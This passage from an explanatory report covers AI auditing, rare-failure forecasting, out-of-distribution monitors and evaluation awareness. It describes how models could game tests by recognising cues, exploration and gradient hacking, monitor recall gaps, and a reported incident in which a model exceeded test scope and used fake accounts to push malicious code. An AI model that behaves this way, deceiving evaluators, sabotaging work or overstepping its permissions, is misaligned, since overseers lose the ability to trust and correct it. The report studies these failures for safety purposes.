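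Repeating the audit may not lower the probability that far, because repeated audits tend to miss the same faults. With chat alone, the agent identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but the one that defers to users even when they are wrong in only 17 of 64. If a second audit also had a 58% chance of finding any fault that the first one missed, two clean audits would reduce the probability from 10% to 1.9%. In the extreme case, where an audit always finds half of all faults and never finds the other half, one clean audit would reduce it to 5.3%, and further audits of the same kind would not lower it further.

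A different kind of search is more useful. Agents given Petri's summaries did worse overall than agents given chat alone, but they identified the deferential model in 41 of 64 audits.

The calculation borrows its success rates from *AuditBench*, and there are several reasons why they may not apply to a real audit:

- The judge in *AuditBench* knew the planted fault and could pick out the right guess among ten. A real auditor gets ten guesses about every model, including sound ones, and must find out which are true. Some correct guesses would fail this check. On the other hand, an auditor may notice that something is wrong without being able to name it, and *AuditBench* gives no credit for that.
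- None of the 56 models was free of a planted fault, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. If 20% of sound models also raised an alarm, a clean audit would still leave a 5.5% probability of a fault. An alarm would mean much less, because only 24% of the models that raised one would be faulty.
- Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than faults that emerge gradually over a long training run. Real faults could then be harder to find.
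- The rates belong to one small auditing model with a fixed budget. A more capable agent may make better use of the same tools.

One experiment that did include sound models is in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that a human auditor with an automated agent correctly separated three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two benign ones, although the benign ones also aroused some suspicion. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and with so few models, the detection rate could still be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78% by the zero-failure calculation.

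The conclusion also depends on the probability of a hidden fault before the audit, which no audit provides. Two people who start at 10% and 50% will still disagree after the same clean result, which lowers their estimates to 4.5% and 29.6%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

An audit can also miss a failure because it is rare. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer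 to each request means one harmful answer a day on average.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict what will happen with far more queries than anyone has tested. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest values, so the method extrapolates those:

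1. Estimate *p* for each query in a test set, even if no query has yet produced the behaviour.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of *n*, where one query in *n* has at least that score.
4. Extend the line to larger *n* and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line.

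For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With a straight-line extrapolation, the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in *n*. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failure would still have reason to expect one later.

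Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and across all test sizes 72% were that close. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

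Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling whole answers. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the queries were different instructions from a developer. When no tested instruction had given the bad option a probability above 50%, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average.

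The method extrapolates in two ways that could fail. The largest forecast covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and forecasting for services that answer billions of queries would mean extending a line fitted to ten points even further. More seriously, the forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distribution shifts. They hope past usage or a small trial will often be representative, but note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new applications for it.

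Even harmless-looking changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. They also used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request would have been in both groups.

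The result also depends on where the prompts come from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output when given prompts that a program assembled from word fragments. The estimates varied substantially with the program's settings, and the paper warns against treating them as rates for real use.

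Developers can bring tests closer to real use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. Eshra and colleagues point out that this direct approach loses precision when failures are very rare. A more capable model may also attract different requests from those in the old conversations.

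## Recognising unfamiliar inputs while a model is in use

Replaying old conversations cannot cover requests that nobody has made yet. While the model is in use, a developer can run an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector alongside it to score each new input by how much it differs from the training data. If the score is above a threshold, the system can refuse, ask a person what to do, or report the case for review. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, describes this approach and notes that it may be unclear what to ask the person, and that there may be no time for an answer.

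### Three ways to score an input

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model that has learned to predict familiar text. If the model gave the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*).

A text in which every token had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

The Mahalanobis distance compares a network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on familiar ones. If *z* is the list of activations for the new input, and *μ* and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations for familiar inputs, then

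distance = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)).

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose one activation usually varies by about 10 and another, unrelated to it, by about 1. A deviation of 5 then counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an input, it may be unfamiliar. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose language-model planner sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table. The networks that estimate an action's value occasionally rated these highly, but their estimates varied about ten times as much for impossible actions as for familiar ones, so a threshold on this variation could separate the two. The researchers chose the thresholds using known impossible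 actions, which is easier than preparing for inputs that nobody has foreseen.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists other scores, including the angle between internal representations and the ratio of the probabilities a language model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector may rate a harmless request in Swahili as very unusual even if the model answers it well. Model B, by contrast, fails on familiar-looking images when the colours reverse.

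The CoinRun agent, which learned to run right instead of going to the coin, is an intermediate case because a coin in the middle of a level is new, but it is a small object in a busy and otherwise familiar scene. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let this agent ask a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, for its next action. When the original agent asked for help whenever it was unsure what to do, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Using an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, to decide when to ask gave better results, especially when the detector used the agent's internal activity, but asking at random moments worked about as well.

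Trinh and colleagues then trained two systems on the levels with moved coins, which a real developer could not do, to find out how well a system could time its requests for help. The system given the game's images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal activity requested help less often when the coin was present, and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, no detector that relies on this activity could detect that the coin has moved.

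Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up in which the supervisor took over for the rest of the level. Deep SVDD and ensemble disagreement again did no better than random requests. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer, which gives it more chances to ask. This is acceptable only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

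### Testing monitors on new kinds of alignment failure

Developers often run a chatbot alongside a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and estimates whether they are unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can catch new kinds of failure that guards miss. Existing guards have been trained on vast collections of safety data, so failures that are new to them are hard to find. Any that researchers did find would probably be added to the next guard's training data.

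They therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations, and checked that it left out seven kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher
- lying about tools, such as telling a user that a playlist exists after the tool returned an error
- hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime
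- insecure code
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy, or flattering users and reinforcing their beliefs instead of telling the truth
- controlling behaviour, which steers users towards actions that harm them.

The guards are built on language models whose original training on general text may have included such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mostly from later training.

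Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flags only 1% of familiar safe conversations. A monitor's recall is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags. They combine a guard with a detector by adding the two scores, giving the detector the largest weight that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They do not use the held-out failures to choose this weight. The table shows recall for guards built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google language model.

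| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
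| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's summary reports that recall rises from 39% to 45%. Those averages include the familiar failures, which the guard mostly catches by itself. On the seven held-out kinds of failure alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%.

The gain also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. If monitors may flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, adding both detectors raises the average over all rows from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, the guard alone averages 44.1%, almost as much as the guard with both detectors at 1%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance at 2% raises the average to 56.3%.

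Perplexity works well for sycophancy because flattery makes many tokens surprising. A lie about a tool may involve only a few unusual tokens in a long conversation, so it hardly changes the average surprise. The Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains where the guard's internal activity was least like its activity on familiar conversations. An ensemble of five guards averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard, because its members gave very similar scores.

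### Larger guards and more varied training

Detectors can sometimes make up for a smaller guard. A guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7% with both detectors, compared with 36.0% for a guard about 20 times as large without any. In the Gemma 2 family, however, the larger guard did better. A 27-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 40.4%, compared with 34.8% for a 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors. So detectors may improve a guard with few extra resources, but a developer cannot count on them to replace a larger guard.

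Another option is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. When Feng and colleagues added six of the seven held-out kinds to the training data and tested on the remaining one, recall averaged about 52%, more than the detectors achieved. Some of this gain comes from similarities between the kinds, such as the two that involve tools. To isolate that effect, they also trained a guard on each added kind separately and counted a failure as caught if any of these guards flagged it. Training on all six together did much better than combining the separate guards for scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool use (41% against 24%), but not for most other kinds. For insecure code, recall was still only 2%.

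### False alarms in Swahili

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. The Mahalanobis distance had helped more against new failures, but if the developer had blocked every conversation it flagged, the chatbot would have been almost unusable for Swahili speakers.

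Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that defines "familiar" for the Mahalanobis distance reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking that the flagged conversations are harmless. This is a fair reply for a large group, such as the speakers of one language, but less convincing for the many small groups whose requests are unusual in different ways. The test also does not show whether the adjusted detector would still flag an *unsafe* conversation in Swahili, now that the language no longer stands out.

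### What it means to miss more than half

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a failure of a new kind, and that a monitor catches 39% of these failures and flags 1% of safe conversations. Out of a million conversations, it flags 390 failures and 9,990 safe conversations, and misses 610 failures. A conversation that passes has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being a failure, not much better than the original 1 in 1,000, so passing the monitor doesn't justify treating a conversation as safe.

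The monitor may still help reveal that a model has a fault, because a repeated failure gives it several chances to detect the problem. If it has a 51% chance of catching each scheming conversation, independently of the others, it will almost certainly flag at least one out of ten. But someone must then recognise that conversation among thousands of false alarms. For insecure code, where recall is 0.6%, the monitor has a better than even chance of missing all of 100 failures.

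These recall figures show how badly a monitor can do on failures its developers did not foresee. They come from guards with deliberately narrow training, so they are not estimates for the monitors companies use.

### Guarantees against disguised inputs

An attacker can often change the pixels of an unfamiliar image slightly and make a classifier confident about it, which defeats any detector that relies on low confidence. In 2022, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, limited this effect with a system called ProoD. It combines an ordinary classifier with a small network that estimates the probability *q* that an image is familiar. With *K* classes, the final probability of class *y* is

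*q* × (classifier's probability of *y*) + (1 − *q*) ÷ *K*.

If *q* is low, every class gets nearly the same probability, however confident the classifier is. To prove that *q* stays low, the researchers take the range of pixel values the attacker can reach and calculate, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values possible inside the small network. With ten classes and a *q* of at most 0.2, the final confidence is at most 28%.

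ProoD classified 95.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It was also tested on pairs of images, each with one familiar image and one picture of a house number. In at least 53% of pairs, ProoD was guaranteed to be more confident about the familiar image, even if an attacker changed each pixel of the house number picture by up to 1% of the full brightness range. Without an attack, it was more confident about the familiar image in 98% of pairs. Standard classifiers had similar accuracy but no guarantee.

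ProoD needs examples of unfamiliar images for training. Its guarantee covers small changes to given images, so an unfamiliar image that already gets a high *q* would pass. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful bound on how many altered images would get past a fixed threshold.

### Scoring the prediction as well as the input

Some detectors also take account of the model's answer. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, developed one for scientific models that predict quantities such as the flow of a fluid. They train a separate generative model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, then use it to estimate how likely the new input *x* and the prediction *ŷ* are to occur together. This likelihood has two parts:

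log *p*(*x*, *ŷ*) = log *p*(*x*) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*).

The first part measures how familiar the input is, and the second how plausible the prediction is for that input.

The 2025 version of *Towards a Certificate of Trust* uses a simple example to show why the input alone is not enough to judge whether a prediction is reliable. A network learns a curve from 5,000 points spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curve is smooth on the left but oscillates rapidly on the right, where the network fails to follow it and predicts values near the average. Inputs on both sides are equally familiar, so a score based only on *x* cannot detect the failure on the right.

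The same problem occurred with simulated fluids. One group of inputs had the highest likelihood but still led to large errors, and input likelihood did not correlate with error overall. The joint likelihood correlated clearly with error, and its flags matched whether the error was large in 94.7% of cases. It was less reliable for outlining brain tumours, at 74.3%. A humidity forecasting model trained on South American data did poorly on Africa and Asia, and the detector flagged both regions entirely.

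Raonic and colleagues describe the link between likelihood and error as heuristic, and it can fail under a concept shift. In about 21% of Model B's training images, shape and colour conflict and colour gives the right label. Such an image paired with Model B's answer therefore looks normal even after the colours reverse.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly adapts OOD detectors to flag false statements in a language model's reasoning.

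### Acting cautiously

A detector is useful only if the system can respond sensibly to an alarm. Plaut argues that AI agents should act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot cover every situation and may leave the right action undetermined. For example, if a coffee-making robot never encountered a vase in training, its training does not show whether breaking one is good, bad or neutral. People are too few and too slow to check every action, so Plaut wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and do nothing or something known to be safe until help arrives.

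A theoretical result supports asking for help. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. It can't learn which is which by trying them, because a mistake is permanent. Plaut and co-workers prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, even if some mistakes are irreparable, while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that knowledge about one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The CoinRun results show that real detectors fall far short of perfect measurement.

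Language-model agents can also stop partway through a task. In an experiment with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, researchers told the agents to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The researchers did not test a prompt that only urged caution, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

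The main practical objection is that agents constantly encounter unfamiliar inputs. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) describes distribution shift as routine in open-ended use, where a single request may combine an unfamiliar group of people, a recent guideline and a new format. An input may also be familiar from one stage of training and new to another, so "unfamiliar" has no single meaning for such models. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 steps per task and each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt about 87% of its tasks.

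Plaut accepts that requests for help could overwhelm supervisors, but replies that nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. That seems right where stopping is safe and a delay does little harm. This answer does not help in an emergency, when doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

Asking for help also relies on the agent's cooperation. Plaut thinks a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty, and intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent after release.

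## Judging a model that may recognise when it is being tested

A misaligned agent that would hide its uncertainty while in use might also hide its faults during a test, if it could recognise the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can cause problems even if the model has no secret plan. The model may have learned to behave well in situations that look like tests and differently in others.

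### A test has its own distribution

Test inputs come from a distribution, as training data and real inputs do. Evaluators try to make that distribution resemble real use, or a distribution shift they are worried about, but small differences remain, such as regular patterns in how the prompts are written. A model can use any of these differences as a cue that it is being tested.

Suppose every image in a laboratory's tests has a thin white border and images in real use have none. Models A and B ignore the border. Model C answers by shape if there is a border and by colour if there isn't.

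| Model | Laboratory test, colours as in training | Laboratory test, colours reversed | Real use, colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Model C | 75% | 75% | 10% |

A laboratory test with reversed colours exposes Model B at once, but Model C passes it. Testing on more bordered images would not expose Model C. The evaluator has to notice that the border matters and then remove it.

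A cue can also be a rare sign of real use. A chatbot that misbehaves only when it sees a sign that occurs in 1% of real conversations and in one test conversation in 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If it passed, the earlier zero-failure calculation would give an upper limit of 0.03% for its failure rate on the test distribution. The sign is 1,000 times as common in real use, so the upper limit there would be 30%.

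### The indistinguishability theorem

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the problem as a theorem about two possible models, *θ* and *θ*′. Each model gives a probability *π*(*a* | *h*, *z*) to every action *a*, where *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is any information the model has about whether it is in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
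2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on *z*.
3. *θ* and *θ*′ behave identically in every tested conversation but differently in some others.

It concludes that no test limited to those conversations can tell *θ* from *θ*′. To prove this, take any record of a test. For a given *z*, its probability is

product over all turns of P(question | conversation so far) × *π*(answer | conversation so far, *z*),

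and averaging over the possible values of *z* gives the overall probability. The questions depend only on the evaluator, and by assumption 3 both models give each answer with the same probability. Every record is therefore equally likely for both models, and so is every score that an evaluator could calculate from it.

The theorem follows almost entirely from assumption 3, that the two models agree on everything the evaluator observes. The proof never uses assumption 2 and would apply equally to two ordinary classifiers that agree on a test set and disagree elsewhere, so the theorem is a version of the underdetermination argument. Evaluation awareness matters because it is a specific reason assumption 3 might hold even for very large and varied tests.

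Assumption 1 is true of every test, but a finite test can still be informative. If evaluators draw conversations at random from real use and the model can't recognise them as tests, 10,000 results without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate. The theorem is about a harder task, identifying the model exactly. Under the theorem, two models count as different even if they disagree only in a conversation that will never take place. A buyer needs to know only that the failure rate stays below a limit.

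Assumption 2 is easy to satisfy. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied the same purpose. Standard supervised training without harmful content was enough. This proves that such models can exist but gives no evidence of how often they arise unintentionally.

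The theorem also doesn't give the probability that the model under test is the bad one. As with the counting arguments discussed earlier, that depends on how likely training is to produce each model that passes. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and says that behavioural tests remain useful for finding faults. The theorem does establish that more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish two models that agree on all such tests. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change the test conditions or use other evidence, such as the model's internals.

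### How much a cue can change behaviour

A second result in the same paper is more useful to an evaluator. If a model can't distinguish tests from real use, it can't behave differently in them. Let *I* be the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether the model is in a test. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, then

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2*I*).

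The difference here is the most that the probability of any kind of action changes between tests and use. *I* is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

The formula is easy to apply to a model that guesses once, "test" or "real", and is right equally often in both settings. The last column shows the largest gap such a model could actually produce.

| How often the guess is right | Information in nats | Limit from the formula | Largest possible gap |
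|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.020 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 75% | 0.131 | 51 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 0.368 | 86 points | 80 points |
| 99% | 0.637 | no limit | 98 points |

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that crosses a bridge over lava in a small grid world. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in real use. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, so it follows the safe path when there are many guardrails and takes a shortcut through the lava when there are few. All three would pass the tests. The guardrail cue carries 0.216 nats, so the formula limits the difference in behaviour between testing and real use to 66 percentage points. The true maximum is 50, because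 half of the real layouts look exactly like the tests.

Evaluators can reduce *I* by making tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations as OpenAI does. Under the formula, making real use look more like the tests would also reduce *I*. For example, if the owner of Model C put a white border on every real image, the model would answer by shape in real use too.

However, an evaluator needs an upper limit on *I* to use the formula as a guarantee. Training a classifier to separate test transcripts from real ones gives only a lower estimate, since the model under test may notice things that the classifier misses. The information also accumulates over a long task, as the model sees more of its surroundings.

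A model that misbehaves whenever it guesses that it isn't being tested will be easy to catch if its guesses are unreliable. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in about 1,000 out of 10,000. To pass, it has to behave well unless it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

### Which evaluations can be trusted

Evan Hubinger considers such a cautious model in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). A model can check some signs of real use more easily than evaluators can fake them, such as the factors of RSA-2048 described in the earlier section on hidden faults. A model that assumes it is being tested until it sees such a sign should therefore be better at recognising tests than evaluators are at disguising them.

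Hubinger separates two kinds of question. A capability evaluation asks whether a model *could* do something if it tried, such as copy itself to other computers. An alignment evaluation asks in what circumstances it *would* try. He then sorts evaluations by method and names the assumption that each one needs:

| Method | Example | Key assumption | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | See how easily prompts get past its refusals | No evaluation gaming | Capabilities and alignment |
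| Train it on the task by reinforcement learning, then test it | Reward it for setting up cloud computers that train other models | No exploration hacking | Capabilities |
| Train it on a random part of a dataset, then test it on the rest | Multiple-choice questions about biological weapons | No gradient hacking | Capabilities |
| Evaluate how well people understand the model | Inspect its internals throughout training | Not yet known | Alignment |

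Evaluation gaming is when a model chooses answers to mislead the evaluator. Ordinary tests don't penalise this, so Hubinger thinks they will be unreliable for advanced models. Training the model on the task makes gaming harder, because the training algorithm should remove any tendency to fail on purpose.

However, reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the model sometimes takes. In exploration hacking, a model never tries the action that would earn the reward, so training never strengthens that action. Evaluators can respond by training the model on human demonstrations, even weak ones, before using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This works less well if the model can tell which tasks people cannot demonstrate. In Hubinger's example, evaluators train a model to search its own internals for deception, but have demonstrations only from other models. A deceptive model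 would know that nobody has caught its kind of deception yet, and could safely fail to find it.

Training on fixed examples avoids this problem because the model doesn't choose what it learns from. A model could then resist only by gradient hacking, that is, thinking in ways that influence how training changes it. For instance, it might commit to failing badly if its goal changes, so that training tends to preserve the goal. Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be very difficult unless the model can edit its own weights or keep a record of its commitments. He would probably trust these evaluations until models are well beyond human ability.

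The methods Hubinger trusts most measure what a model can do after training on the task, and are poor guides to what it does by default. He thought this was acceptable in 2023, when most models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Understanding a model's internals might eventually support an alignment evaluation, but nobody knew how to measure that understanding reliably.

His standard for ordinary tests may be stricter than necessary. He writes that evaluators probably have to believe that the model has no awareness of its situation at all, but a model can recognise a test and still have no reason to behave differently in it. Ordinary tests are also informative when the model fails, since a model trying to look safe would not fail on purpose.

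### Better behaviour or better recognition

Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test, or by asking it to sort test transcripts from real ones. Neither method measures whether the suspicion changes what the model does. To measure that, evaluators have to vary the cues that suggest a test and compare the model's behaviour, as Santos-Grueiro did with Llama.

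A dispute in 2026 shows why this matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model tried to get harmful code past a real developer and used fake accounts to press for approval.

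XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both say no other model in the tests behaved as aggressively as Mythos 5. The two organisations disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training, or the newer models could have recognised that they were being tested.

The rate of bad behaviour alone can't show whether a model was trained better or just recognises more tests. Suppose a newer model would still misbehave in 21% (nine in 43) of the runs it believed were real, but never in a run it recognised as a test. If it recognised nine runs in ten, evaluators would see misbehaviour in about 2% of runs. Better training could produce the same rate.

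Evaluators could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. With 43 runs, there would be about four of these, and a model that still misbehaved 21% of the time would have a 39% chance of behaving well in all four. Evaluators would need many more runs, and they would have to assume that the model writes down its suspicions.

The original 21% is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%. It also comes from runs without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to generally released models, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary customers.

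### Anthropic's case for low risk

Developers have to decide whether to use their models despite this uncertainty. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, and this argument focuses on Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

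The report considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation misuses that access. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight ways the report expects this to happen. They include doing poor safety research on purpose, hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying the model's own weights to outside computers. The list is similar to a shift set because the main argument covers only these routes to harm. Anthropic argues separately that the list is sufficient. The commentary finds this argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of other routes.

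The report separates misalignment that Anthropic has already seen from misalignment that it hasn't. It then divides the unknown kind in two. Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment appears only on particular inputs. For each kind, the risk is roughly

chance that it exists × harm it would do × chance that nothing stops the harm.

Leaving aside the last factor, which concerns monitoring and containment, the argument looks like this:

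| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Combined with harm | Low expected harm (Claim 4) |

The distinction is useful because tests provide much better evidence about pervasive faults. A fault that shows in one conversation in 100 should appear about 100 times in a test of 10,000 conversations. Model C's fault never appears in the laboratory, however many images the evaluator tries. But a test can miss even a pervasive fault if the model recognises the test and hides the fault.

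Claim 1 is meant to rule out this possibility. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. The commentary calls it the most important claim because much of the later argument treats the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none. In Hubinger's terms, Claim 1 is about capability, so evidence for it is more trustworthy if it comes from models trained to evade the checks than from models merely asked to try.

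Claim 2 concerns faults that Anthropic has found. According to the commentary, the company considers them worrying but not catastrophic, and thinks the models were only trying to do well at their tasks. This conclusion came with two caveats. A model that deliberately underperforms is hard to detect, and Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's tests of Mythos 5, so the report lacked some of the most relevant evidence about one of its two main models.

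Claim 3 has four supporting arguments:

- **Earlier models.** Anthropic hasn't found severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. This assumes that the checks would have detected it, and that a more capable model won't be different in kind.
- **Deliberately misaligned models.** Researchers have trained models to be pervasively misaligned, and the results were easy to notice. Anthropic also thinks that ordinary training is unlikely to have such a strong effect. The commentary finds this argument weak. Faults that people plant may be more obvious than faults that develop by accident, as Sheshadri and colleagues warned about *AuditBench*.
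- **The training process.** Anthropic considers it somewhat unlikely that the particular training it used produced unknown pervasive misalignment. In the commentary's summary, a model would be unlikely to misbehave in use if it had never behaved similarly in training. The CoinRun agent did exactly that when the coin moved, so this argument gives little protection against context-dependent faults.
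- **The alignment assessment.** Anthropic tested the models in many ways that could have revealed misalignment. It believes that evaluation awareness did not invalidate the results and that training did not teach the models merely to pass.

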